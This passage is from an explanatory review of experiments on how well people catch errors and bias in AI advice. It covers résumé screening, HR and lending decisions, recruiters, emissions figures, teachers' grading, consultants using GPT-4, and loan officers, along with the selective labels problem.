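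Among the 15% who called the advice unimportant, choices moved by an average of 4 points when a severe bias matched the stereotypes and 49 points when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist the kind of bias they already know about. If so, that resistance would do little to protect against an AI with an unfamiliar bias.

These numbers may not carry over fully to recruiters, because most participants had little or no experience of hiring, although experience did not help to predict how people chose. Participants completed 2,300 screenings, and the researchers dropped the 345 (15%) in which they picked the unqualified man, which suggests that a fair number were not reading closely. It is hard to say whether dropping these screenings raised or lowered the apparent reliance on the AI. Some of these participants may have ignored the AI altogether, while others may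 have accepted its two ticks and guessed at the third place, which would mean picking the unqualified man one time in three. The researchers removed another 429 screenings because an early version of the software recommended candidates at the wrong rates, leaving 1,526.

Some participants took an implicit association test before the screening and others took it afterwards. The test times how quickly people pair racial groups with words such as "competent", and employers use it in bias training. According to the university's statement, bias dropped 13% among those who took it first. The paper supports only the weaker claim that taking the test first changed how preferences differed between well-paid and badly paid jobs. That overall interaction was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% was. The effect also did not vary detectably with the AI's advice.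 At most, the test may have shifted whom people preferred in general, and there is no good evidence that it made them less likely to follow a biased AI.

### Professionals who discounted the advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran a larger experiment with people who hire and lend for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the applicants were real people and that the choices had real consequences for both the applicants and the people deciding.

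The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up rows of four small numbers, as a stand-in for a job. Each also chose how much, if anything, to repay on a loan of 100 points that had grown to 300. On average they completed 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict from applicants' personal details who would do well. For each task, a "generic" model used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one left them out. The longer report by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, gives accuracies of about 91% for the generic models and 84.5% for the fair ones. The researchers had no separate test data and warn that the models may do worse on new people. Both generic models strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans.

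Finally, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. They saw each applicant's gender, age group, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Those with an AI also saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told them in advance whether their AI took account of gender and nationality, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

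The professionals had money at stake. Each HR professional earned 4 points for every sum completed by one of the applicants they had hired, minus a wage of 100 points (€4.30). An average applicant would have brought in about €6. Each banker kept whatever one of their borrowers repaid.

When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other (such as a plus against a minus), professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

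Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The professionals did give the AI's advice less weight than it deserved, but no group received the same advice from a person, so the experiment can't show that the professionals disliked advice from an algorithm in particular. People often discount advice from any source, as they did in Darrah and colleagues' studies.

This weak influence still changed who got hired or funded. Professionals without AI chose women somewhat more often than comparable men. With the fair AI that difference disappeared, and with the generic AI women were chosen less often than comparable men. The generic AI also moved choices against Italians, though this result is less clear because the group without AI already leaned towards Germans.

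People who barely follow an AI's advice can still pick up its bias, because a small influence adds up when it always favours the same group. Suppose that a hundred pairs each contain an equally good man and woman, and the AI always favours the man. Professionals who would otherwise choose 50 men and 50 women might choose 55 men and 45 women after seeing its advice. They would disagree with the AI nearly half the time, but that wouldn't protect applicants from its bias, because the disagreements may have nothing to do with the bias.

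The researchers also tested a concern, taken from the economist T. A. Khan, that a fair AI could help a prejudiced manager discriminate more precisely by giving him better information. For example, a manager might hire a man unless the woman is at least two points better. If a woman worth 7 points competes with a man worth 6, and an accurate AI reveals those values, he hires the man. If he has to guess, he may rate the woman at 8 and the man at 5, and hire her. The experiment did not support this concern. Before choosing, the professionals had stated which types of applicant they preferred, and those preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had a fair AI, a generic one or none.

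That finding also bears on the researchers' conclusion that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This pattern could have a simpler explanation than selective adherence. Someone who gives the AI's advice the same small weight in every decision will still agree with the AI more often when it matches their own preferences.

Afterwards the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals and held small workshops with them. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, but their answers suggest that reviewers may let bias through for reasons that have little to do with trust in machines. A loan officer may notice that the system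 marks down a certain group and let the decision stand because she assumes the bank chose the system and wants it that way, in which case telling her that AI makes mistakes would not change her mind.

The interviewees also complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well, so they had no way to find out that the AI would have earned them more. They wanted guidance on when to override the AI. They were happier to let an AI analyse data than guide decisions, and they doubted that it could judge an interview, although an interview grade was part of the advice they had received in the experiment.

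### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In Dell'Acqua's experiment every application had a right answer, so he could count mistakes. He hired 181 recruiters from an online freelancing platform at their normal rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each assessed 44 applicants for a software engineering job. He told them to judge only mathematical ability and to select everyone above a certain level. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested adults' maths in 24 countries. Dell'Acqua knew each applicant's score, but the recruiters had to infer it from details such as education.

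Three groups of recruiters had advice from an AI, which was right almost every time for one group, about 85% of the time for another and about 75% for the third. A fourth group had no AI. The 85% system was the best of those that some 400 software engineers had built for an earlier study, and the 75% system combined two middling ones. All the recruiters judged the first four applications alone. The AI groups began getting advice with the next eight, and on those eight everyone learned after each decision whether it was correct. The recruiters got no feedback on the remaining 32, and the main results include only these. Dell'Acqua removed 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions.

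Adding his estimated effects to the average for the group without AI gives these results:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
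| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the weaker AI because the stronger one let them "fall asleep at the wheel". But the share of correct decisions was one percentage point higher with the weaker AI (p = 0.52). A gap at least that large would turn up by chance about half the time if the two AIs had the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the weaker AI led to more correct decisions.

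The case for a difference rests on the confidence-weighted score, where the p-value is 0.06, or 0.05 once Dell'Acqua also adjusts for the recruiters' experience and initial accuracy. Correct decisions scored from 6 if the recruiter was not at all confident to 10 if extremely confident, while wrong ones scored from 5 down to 1 as confidence rose. A group can therefore score higher by being more confident when right and less confident when wrong, without making more correct decisions. Confidence that better matches accuracy would be useful to an employer that sends doubtful cases for a second opinion, but the invitation decision is what matters to applicants.

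The result for time is much firmer, because the difference between the two imperfect AIs is far too large to be due to chance. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds, or 50%, longer on each application than those without AI. They did not click significantly more often, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about the same information, perhaps comparing their own view with the AI's.

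But recruiters didn't behave quite as Dell'Acqua's model predicts. In the model, any useful AI saves recruiters some effort, so those with the weaker AI should work less than those with none, and those with the better AI should work least. In the experiment, the weaker AI slowed recruiters down. Those with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so there is little sign that the better AI made them less attentive.

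In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, Jason Collins (2024) compared the recruiters with the AI on its own. His figures of 72.3%, 75.4% and 74.4% match the paper's. Recruiters with the 75% AI did not improve on its accuracy, and recruiters with the 85% AI intervened enough to bring its accuracy down to 74%. The 85% AI alone would have beaten all these groups. It would even have matched the recruiters with near-perfect advice, because they rejected about 15% of that advice despite knowing that it was right more than 99% of the time. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

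The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the 85% AI's decisions recruiters corrected and how many they spoiled. Recruiters departed from the AI in about 26 of every 100 decisions and ended up with about 11 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone, so they must have corrected about 8 and spoiled about 18. That gives a catch rate of roughly 52% and a false override rate of 22%. The catch rate was 2.4 times the false override rate, but with an AI that is wrong 15% of the time, it must be 5.7 times as high for review to break even.

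Recruiters departed from the 75% AI in 47 of every 100 decisions and still matched its accuracy. By the same calculation, this would mean that they caught about 95% of its errors while spoiling 31% of its correct answers, which is hard to believe of people who are right 72% of the time on their own. The 53% agreement is also suspiciously low. Two judges with these accuracy levels and unrelated mistakes would agree about 61% of the time without seeing each other's answers. Either the recruiters somehow learned where this AI went wrong, or the agreement figure doesn't measure quite what it appears to. Collins's argument holds in both cases because it depends only on accuracy.

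Applying his advice to hiring as a whole would be a mistake. The recruiters had to predict a test score from survey data, and nobody had met the applicants. The developers had built the AI to predict the same score from the same survey, so there was no risk that it would accurately predict something other than what the recruiters were asked to judge. A firm that wants to know who would run a shift well has no such score to check against.

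Dell'Acqua attributes most of the weaker AI's benefit to experienced recruiters, who relied more readily on their own judgement. He estimates that the 75% AI raised their accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters, while near-perfect advice raised it by 10.9 points, compared with 16.8. Experienced recruiters' readiness to disagree with the AI plausibly helps them when its advice is poor and holds them back when it is excellent. However, the margins of error are wide enough that both differences could be due to chance, and recruiters rated their own experience.

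Another doubt arises because the recruiters' instructions described the two AIs differently in tone as well as in stated accuracy. They said that the better AI had performed "very well", that the firm was "very pleased" with the candidates selected, and that the AI had made "a few mistakes" and was right in "the vast majority" of cases, about 85%. The weaker one had performed "well", the firm was "pleased", and the AI had made "some mistakes" and was right in "the large majority" of cases, about 75%. Collins points out that any of these differences could have caused the effect, and he suspects that the percentages did nothing. If so, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it less warmly. The practice round probably did little to help recruiters tell the two systems apart, since in eight applications the better AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the weaker one 2. Collins would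 like someone to repeat the experiment with the phrases mixed, and he expects the difference in recruiters' accuracy to vanish. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect that might affect reliance:

| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues | Dell'Acqua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Online participants, most with little or no hiring experience | HR and banking professionals | Freelance recruiters |
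| Pay | Flat fee | Depended on how a chosen applicant performed | Hourly rate plus a bonus for accuracy |
| Time | Four minutes for five résumés | Up to 30 minutes (hiring) or 44 (lending) for the whole session | An hour for 44 applications |
| Differences between applicants | None intended among the qualified four | Real, but hard to see | Real, with a known test score |
| Measure of reliance | Majority from the group the AI favoured | Choice of the higher-graded applicant | Yes/no decision that matched the AI's |
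| Result | Up to 90% | About 55% | 53% to 85% |

The percentages in the last row are not directly comparable, because people who never saw the advice would score differently on each measure. Wilson's participants would score about 50%. The European professionals would probably score a little over 50%, since they shared some of the AI's preferences. A recruiter in Dell'Acqua's experiment who ignored the 85%-accurate AI would still have agreed with it about 66% of the time, because both were usually right, so the 74% he reports shows only a modest effect of the advice. Compared with these baselines, his recruiters look much more like the European professionals than the raw percentages suggest, because both groups had good advice and used it too little.

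Wilson's participants are the exception, and the likeliest explanation is that they had so little else to go on. When four candidates are equally good, any nudge can decide the choice. The professionals in Italy and Germany were choosing between people who differed in education, income and interview score, and they had opinions about all three. The researchers had also asked them to state their preferences first and showed these back in a table, which may have made them more attached to their own criteria. The form of the advice could also have mattered. A tick is hard to dispute, whereas a list of grades lets a banker discount the total if they think the AI gives age too much weight.

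Pay does not explain the difference in any simple way. The professionals whose earnings depended on the outcome earned less than they could have because they ignored a good adviser. Paying people for results helps only if they can tell which advice leads to good results, and these professionals got no feedback that would have taught them this.

The warning about discrimination isn't a convincing explanation either. If it had put professionals off the generic AI, they should have followed the fair AI more, and they didn't. Expertise remains a possible explanation, because professionals may trust their own judgement more than amateurs do. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters seem to have behaved that way, but people with hiring experience in Wilson's sample chose no differently from the rest. To separate the effect of expertise from that of how close the candidates were, researchers would have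 to give recruiters Wilson's task twice, once with equal candidates and once with a clear best candidate whom the AI had marked with a cross.

A recruiter could face both situations in one afternoon. She has her own reasons to prefer one strong applicant to another, and may override good advice too readily. Further down the list, where dozens of CVs look much alike and she has seconds for each, a score can determine who goes through.

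None of the three experiments tested the kind of error in the chargehand's file, a false statement that a reviewer could disprove by opening the CV. Wilson's ticks contained no factual claims about anyone. The other two AIs predicted an applicant's maths score or willingness to repay, which a reviewer could not look up in any document. To measure how often reviewers catch errors that a careful reader could prove wrong, researchers have to plant such errors in an experiment.

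## Experiments that plant errors in other professional work

To plant an error, researchers knowingly show people a wrong output. They then count how many people correct it, which measures the catch rate directly. Most of the hiring experiments couldn't do this. Researchers have run experiments of this kind, or close to it, with people checking company figures, teachers grading exercises and management consultants advising a client.

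Researchers also need a comparison group to tell how many of the misses the AI caused. This group sees either no output or the same wrong output attributed to a human. Some of the outputs also have to be correct, so that the experiment can measure how many correct outputs people would change to wrong ones. None of the experiments below fully meets both conditions.

### Checking figures in company reports

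Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured both missed errors and false overrides in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure. The researchers wrote the suggestions but presented them as figures an AI had taken from the tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. The results are based on the remaining seven, four of which were wrong.

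Participants caught 82% of errors that garbled the figure itself, for instance by swapping two digits. They caught about 77% when the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category in the table. They caught only 31% when they had to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct suggestion also required specialist knowledge of two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

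Understanding an unfamiliar word such as "chargehand" takes the same kind of knowledge. Putting the source document next to the AI's output makes copying errors easy to catch but helps much less with errors of interpretation.

Participants handled about 67% of the seven suggestions correctly, whereas accepting every suggestion would have been right only 43% of the time. If the four wrong suggestions contained one error of each type the researchers describe, participants caught about 67% of the errors on average and wrongly overrode about 33% of the correct suggestions. Most of these overrides involved the one table on purchased electricity. If the AI were wrong only 10% of the time, the same people would correct 67 errors per 1,000 outputs but wrongly override about 300 correct ones, or nearly 90 if the electricity table is excluded. They would probably also catch fewer errors if errors were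 that rare.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI, cites this experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less often when correcting it takes extra effort. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They missed more errors than the other half but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other half, and there was no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made them less willing to reject suggestions without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

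Whether that does harm depends on which mistake is worse. A bank might require a written justification only when a loan officer overrides the system. If officers responded as these participants did, they would make fewer needless overrides but would also leave more of the system's mistaken refusals uncorrected.

The report also cites the finding that people who liked AI corrected fewer errors. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views were also more accurate, and Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance. But four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so anyone inclined to reject suggestions would score well without being any better at spotting errors. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, so with a more reliable AI they could be less accurate than the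 enthusiasts.

Participants who started with three wrong suggestions were no more vigilant afterwards than those who started with three right ones. Offering the most accurate tenth of participants a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 fee didn't improve accuracy either. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to win. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, so a time log would not have revealed the misses.

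The experiment had no comparison group that worked without suggestions. Many of those who missed the error about the rules might have picked the wrong figure even without a suggestion, so the 31% can't be attributed to automation bias alone.

### A wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 teachers in Greece on grading, a task from their own work. Each teacher saw one student exercise, a list that marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and an existing grade of 5 out of 10. That grade was too harsh in one version of the exercise, where four correct answers deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, where one correct answer deserved a 2. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI. The teachers then entered the grade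 they thought the work deserved.

The outcome measure was the difference between the teacher's grade and the fair one, which would be three points if the teacher left the 5 unchanged.

| | Grade too harsh (5 instead of 8) | Grade too lenient (5 instead of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error left, colleague's grade | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Average error left, AI's grade | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Effect of the AI label, adjusted | +0.30 | −0.11 |

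When the grade was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label had no statistically significant effect. The margin of error for lenient grades is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but the difference between the two effects was significant when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together.

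The label's effect is small compared with how much error the teachers left uncorrected under either label. With the list in front of them, they left roughly half of a harsh three-point error in place and more than 60% of a lenient one. The task required no expertise and hardly any searching, much like checking the gauges in the flight simulator. A few teachers may have had reasons to depart from the list, since some wrote in their comments that they take illness, learning difficulties or a bad family situation into account when they grade. Such generosity would leave more of a lenient error in place and less of a harsh one, which fits the table, but it can't explain the label's effect, because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

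Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article about the study, says that teachers were less likely to correct a harsh grade from an AI. The published averages don't quite establish that, because a wider gap could also mean that teachers made smaller corrections. Teachers left more of the lenient error in place than of the harsh one, though the article's statement that they corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whoever made them could suggest that they dealt with these well.

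The AI label had the clearest effect on harsh grades among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their technological skills highly. In each of these groups, it added 0.44 to 0.53 points to the remaining error. Among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science teachers and those less confident with technology, the effect was small and could have been zero. Some of these comparisons, including the one by age, are uncertain because the margins of error overlap. Teaching experience made no significant difference. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites an older study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a system disagreed with them.

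Rigissa Megalokonomou, who co-wrote the study, attributes the result to people taking strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is thin. The teachers rated the grader's ability only after entering their own grade, so the rating may reflect the decision as much as explain it. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh.

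If reviewers in hiring and lending behave the same way, the consequences could be worse than in schools. A wrongly low score leads to a rejection or a refused loan, and a wrongly high one leads to a bad hire or a default. The employer or lender will often notice the bad hire or the default, but because of selective labels it can't see who was wrongly turned away. Reviewers who are slower to question an AI's low scores would therefore let through the errors that are hardest to find afterwards.

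The experiment doesn't show, however, that harsh errors survive review more often than lenient ones. The AI label made teachers less willing to raise a student's grade, but they were already fairly willing to do so. A recruiter with one vacancy and 200 applicants has less reason to be generous. Goulas and colleagues also didn't test grades close to a pass mark, where the decision would have been more like rejecting someone.

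### Advice that fits a stereotype

Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc also used human advice as the comparison. They gave people in the Netherlands a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, both in a first study of 605 people and in a second of 904. The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between the algorithm's predictions and the expert's.

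In a third study, of 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. They ran it soon after a national scandal over discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefits system, and suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to biased algorithms. The study doesn't rule out other explanations. Civil servants may be more careful than the public in such cases, or the result of the second study may not be very robust.

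"No automation bias" here means only that people gave an algorithm no more weight than a human expert. They could still have given both too much, and it makes little difference to the teacher with the wrong prediction whose advice the official trusted. Averages can also hide selective adherence, so a firm that tests its recruiters with planted errors would have to vary whom the errors are about.

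### Consultants with a persuasive wrong answer

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) included a comparison group without AI. The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants who did not manage others. They had an incentive to do well, because taking part seriously counted towards their annual bonus, the bottom 5% lost that credit, and supervisors heard about the top 20%.

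About half of the consultants, 373, had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed and pretested the case so that GPT-4, given all the material, would reach the wrong conclusion. Unlike in the other experiments, they didn't plant a particular sentence, because each consultant had their own conversation with the AI.

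One group worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence and persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across the two AI groups, access to GPT-4 reduced the share of correct recommendations by 19 percentage points. Of the 29% who got the case wrong with GPT-4 alone, about half would probably have got it wrong anyway, judging by the group without AI. In the group that also received instructions on using GPT-4, 40% got the case wrong, and more than half of those errors came from having the AI. The difference between the two AI groups falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but there is no sign that the instructions taught the consultants when to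 doubt the tool.

The last row of the table may matter most to anyone who reviews a colleague's work. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. If a manager checked the reasoning in such a recommendation without going back to the interview notes, a wrong answer would be more likely to satisfy them if it had been written with AI.

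The other half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks about launching a new shoe, all of which GPT-4 did well. Those with AI completed more tasks, worked faster, and produced answers that graders rated about 30% higher. The researchers picked the brand case because the AI failed at it, so the experiment doesn't measure how often consultants run into such cases. It does show that skilled and motivated people had trouble recognising such a case when it came from the same kind of work as tasks the AI did well.

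The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models are much more capable and would probably solve this case from the same spreadsheet and notes, so the 19-point loss does not predict how consultants who use AI now would perform. Dell'Acqua and his co-authors expected newer models to handle more tasks. Better AI makes wrong recommendations rarer, but the models of reviewers' effort suggest that consultants would also check for them less.

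### Managers who forecast with a chatbot

Consultants in the brand case could find the right answer in the documents, but a person who asks an AI for help with a forecast can't check its reply against anything. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed nearly 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, and the other half discussed the share with their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. The discussion groups became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

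The experiment had hundreds of forecasters but covered only one share and one month. If Nvidia's price had jumped that month, the optimists' forecasts could have been more accurate than those of the cautious groups. Parra-Moyano and his co-authors' best-supported finding is therefore that ChatGPT and peers pushed the managers in opposite directions. One outcome can't show whether the ChatGPT users' forecasts would be worse in general.

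Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked language models to forecast share returns over short periods. The models predicted that trends would continue, although individual shares that have done well recently tend to fall back. Their forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow, which is a form of overconfidence. According to notes on a talk about this work (Princeton, 2026), the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded.

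Chen and colleagues note that people extrapolate in a similar way. A manager who expects a rising share price to keep rising, and gets the same prediction from a chatbot, may take it as an independent second opinion even though it reflects the same bias as her own. This resembles double counting in the formal models, except that the manager and the chatbot share a bias rather than evidence. A credit analyst who asks a chatbot whether a growing business will keep growing could be misled in the same way.

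### Pooled results

One possible objection to many of these experiments is that the participants had little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which reviews studies of AI systems that explain their outputs, counts nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. Its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the numbers are approximate. Five of the nine studies gave crowd workers tasks they had no stake in or knew nothing about. The studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and they include all four that found none. The survey concludes that much of the bias in earlier studies may come from participants having no incentive to review the advice properly.

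That is plausible, but expertise and incentives aren't enough, since the Boston consultants had both and still did worse with AI. The survey also counts studies without weighting them by size, and experts differ from crowd workers in what they know as well as in how much they care. In the experiment with company reports, people most often missed the errors that took knowledge to spot, and offering them more money did not help.

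The broadest pooled estimate comes from a meta-analysis that Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published in 2024. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. For each result, they compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but it did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

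The two results are compatible. Suppose a loan officer judges 70 of 100 applications correctly by herself and the AI judges 90 correctly. With the AI's advice, she corrects five of its ten errors but changes 15 of its 90 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 80 right. That is ten more than she gets right alone and ten fewer than the AI does. If the bank compares this result only with her own past record, it will conclude that the combination is a success. A comparison with the AI's record would show that she should have accepted the AI's advice unchanged.

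The combinations did worse in tasks where people had to make a decision, such as classifying or predicting something. Results were significantly better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* notes that its findings fit this pattern, since the consultants did better with AI on the creative tasks and worse on the brand decision. This is probably partly because someone writing a text with AI can keep the good parts and rewrite the rest, while someone given a yes/no recommendation can only accept or reject it.

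People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the break-even condition, since the more accurate of the two will more often be right when they disagree.

All the experiments in the meta-analysis are at least three years old. AI systems have improved since then, so the AI alone probably now does better than the human alone on more decision tasks. But an employer or bank has to know whether the human or the AI is better before it can use the meta-analysis's result, and selective labels make that hard to find out.

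## What happens in working organisations

A lender can usually look up how often its loan officers overrode the credit model, but not how often they were right to. Suppose the model recommends refusing 100 applicants. An officer lends to 20 of them anyway, and 18 repay. Most of those overrides were right, but some of the 80 applicants she refused would have repaid too. The lender doesn't know how many, so it can't work out what share of the model's wrong refusals she caught. And when the model recommends a loan and she refuses it, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

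This is called the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions, where a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same problem at a child-maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are known only for the calls staff pass on for investigation.

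Refused applicants might not have repaid at the same rate as accepted ones with the same income, debts and credit history, because the officer may have refused them for a reason that isn't in the file, such as a vague answer about where the money would go. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers have private information of this kind, the data may only give a range for how the human and the algorithm compare. To get a single answer, an analyst has to assume that the officer's refusals were effectively random among applicants with the same recorded details, so that those refused would have repaid as often as those accepted.

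Random assignment recovers part of the missing information. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two officers. The stricter one approves 700 loans, of which 35 default, and the more lenient one approves 800, of which 65 default. Because the two groups of applicants are alike, the lenient officer's extra 100 loans account for about 30 extra defaults, provided that he would also have accepted everyone the stricter officer did. The lender can estimate that about 30% of borderline applicants, those whom only the lenient officer would accept, default, and can judge whether it pays to refuse them. It learns nothing about applicants whom both officers would refuse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out the problem for data in which several people decide similar cases.

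Researchers can also randomly vary what reviewers see or how much freedom they have, then compare what happens to whole groups of applicants. Where they can't randomise, they have to rely on naturally occurring differences between reviewers.

### Managers who overruled a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, relied on such differences. They studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test of skills and personality, and an algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red rating. The firms showed managers the rating and encouraged them to use it, but managers could hire whom they liked. The data cover about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires by 445 managers after the test was introduced.

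In an early version of the analysis, workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Longer stays were valuable to these firms because the first several weeks were paid training and the median worker left after 99 days. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed an average of 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These gaps may understate how well the test predicts, because managers presumably hired only the most promising applicants rated yellow or red.

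Hoffman and his co-authors counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They couldn't observe how long the rejected green applicants would have stayed, so they compared managers who had similar applicants. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only because an interview revealed something the test missed, those workers should have stayed longer. Some exceptions were probably right, but the pattern suggests that many came from bias or misjudgement.

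The firms' records did not include job offers, which weakens this conclusion. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception in the data, even though the manager did not choose to make one. Managers may also have made more exceptions when their green applicants were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues ran further analyses to limit both problems, but could not rule them out without random assignment.

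The managers might also have cared about something other than how long workers stayed. The company that sold the test advertised it as a way to reduce staff turnover, so judging managers by turnover favours the test. The researchers also had output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers in return.

### Loan officers and credit models

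Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that loan officers at a small-business lender in China did slightly better than the AI they reviewed. The AI assesses each application using more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

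The study covers 18,490 loans approved by 24 officers in 2024. On average, the officers offered 27% more credit than the AI recommended, at an interest rate of 14.5% instead of 18.2%, and for 25 months instead of 17. Chen and colleagues calculated an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 on the AI's terms. The average gain was only 0.2% of the amount lent, and on about 43% of the loans the officer's changes reduced the profit. The calculation leaves out what the company pays its officers.

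The profit on the AI's terms is an estimate, because nobody made those loans. The researchers assumed that a borrower offered less credit would have drawn proportionately less and defaulted just as often. They also assumed that if the AI recommended refusal, the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. Permanent losses were very rare, partly because the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business partners to shame the borrower into paying. When nearly everyone repays in the end, lending more is usually more profitable, and most of the difference in profit came from the size of the loans. The result is therefore better evidence about setting loan terms than about spotting bad borrowers.

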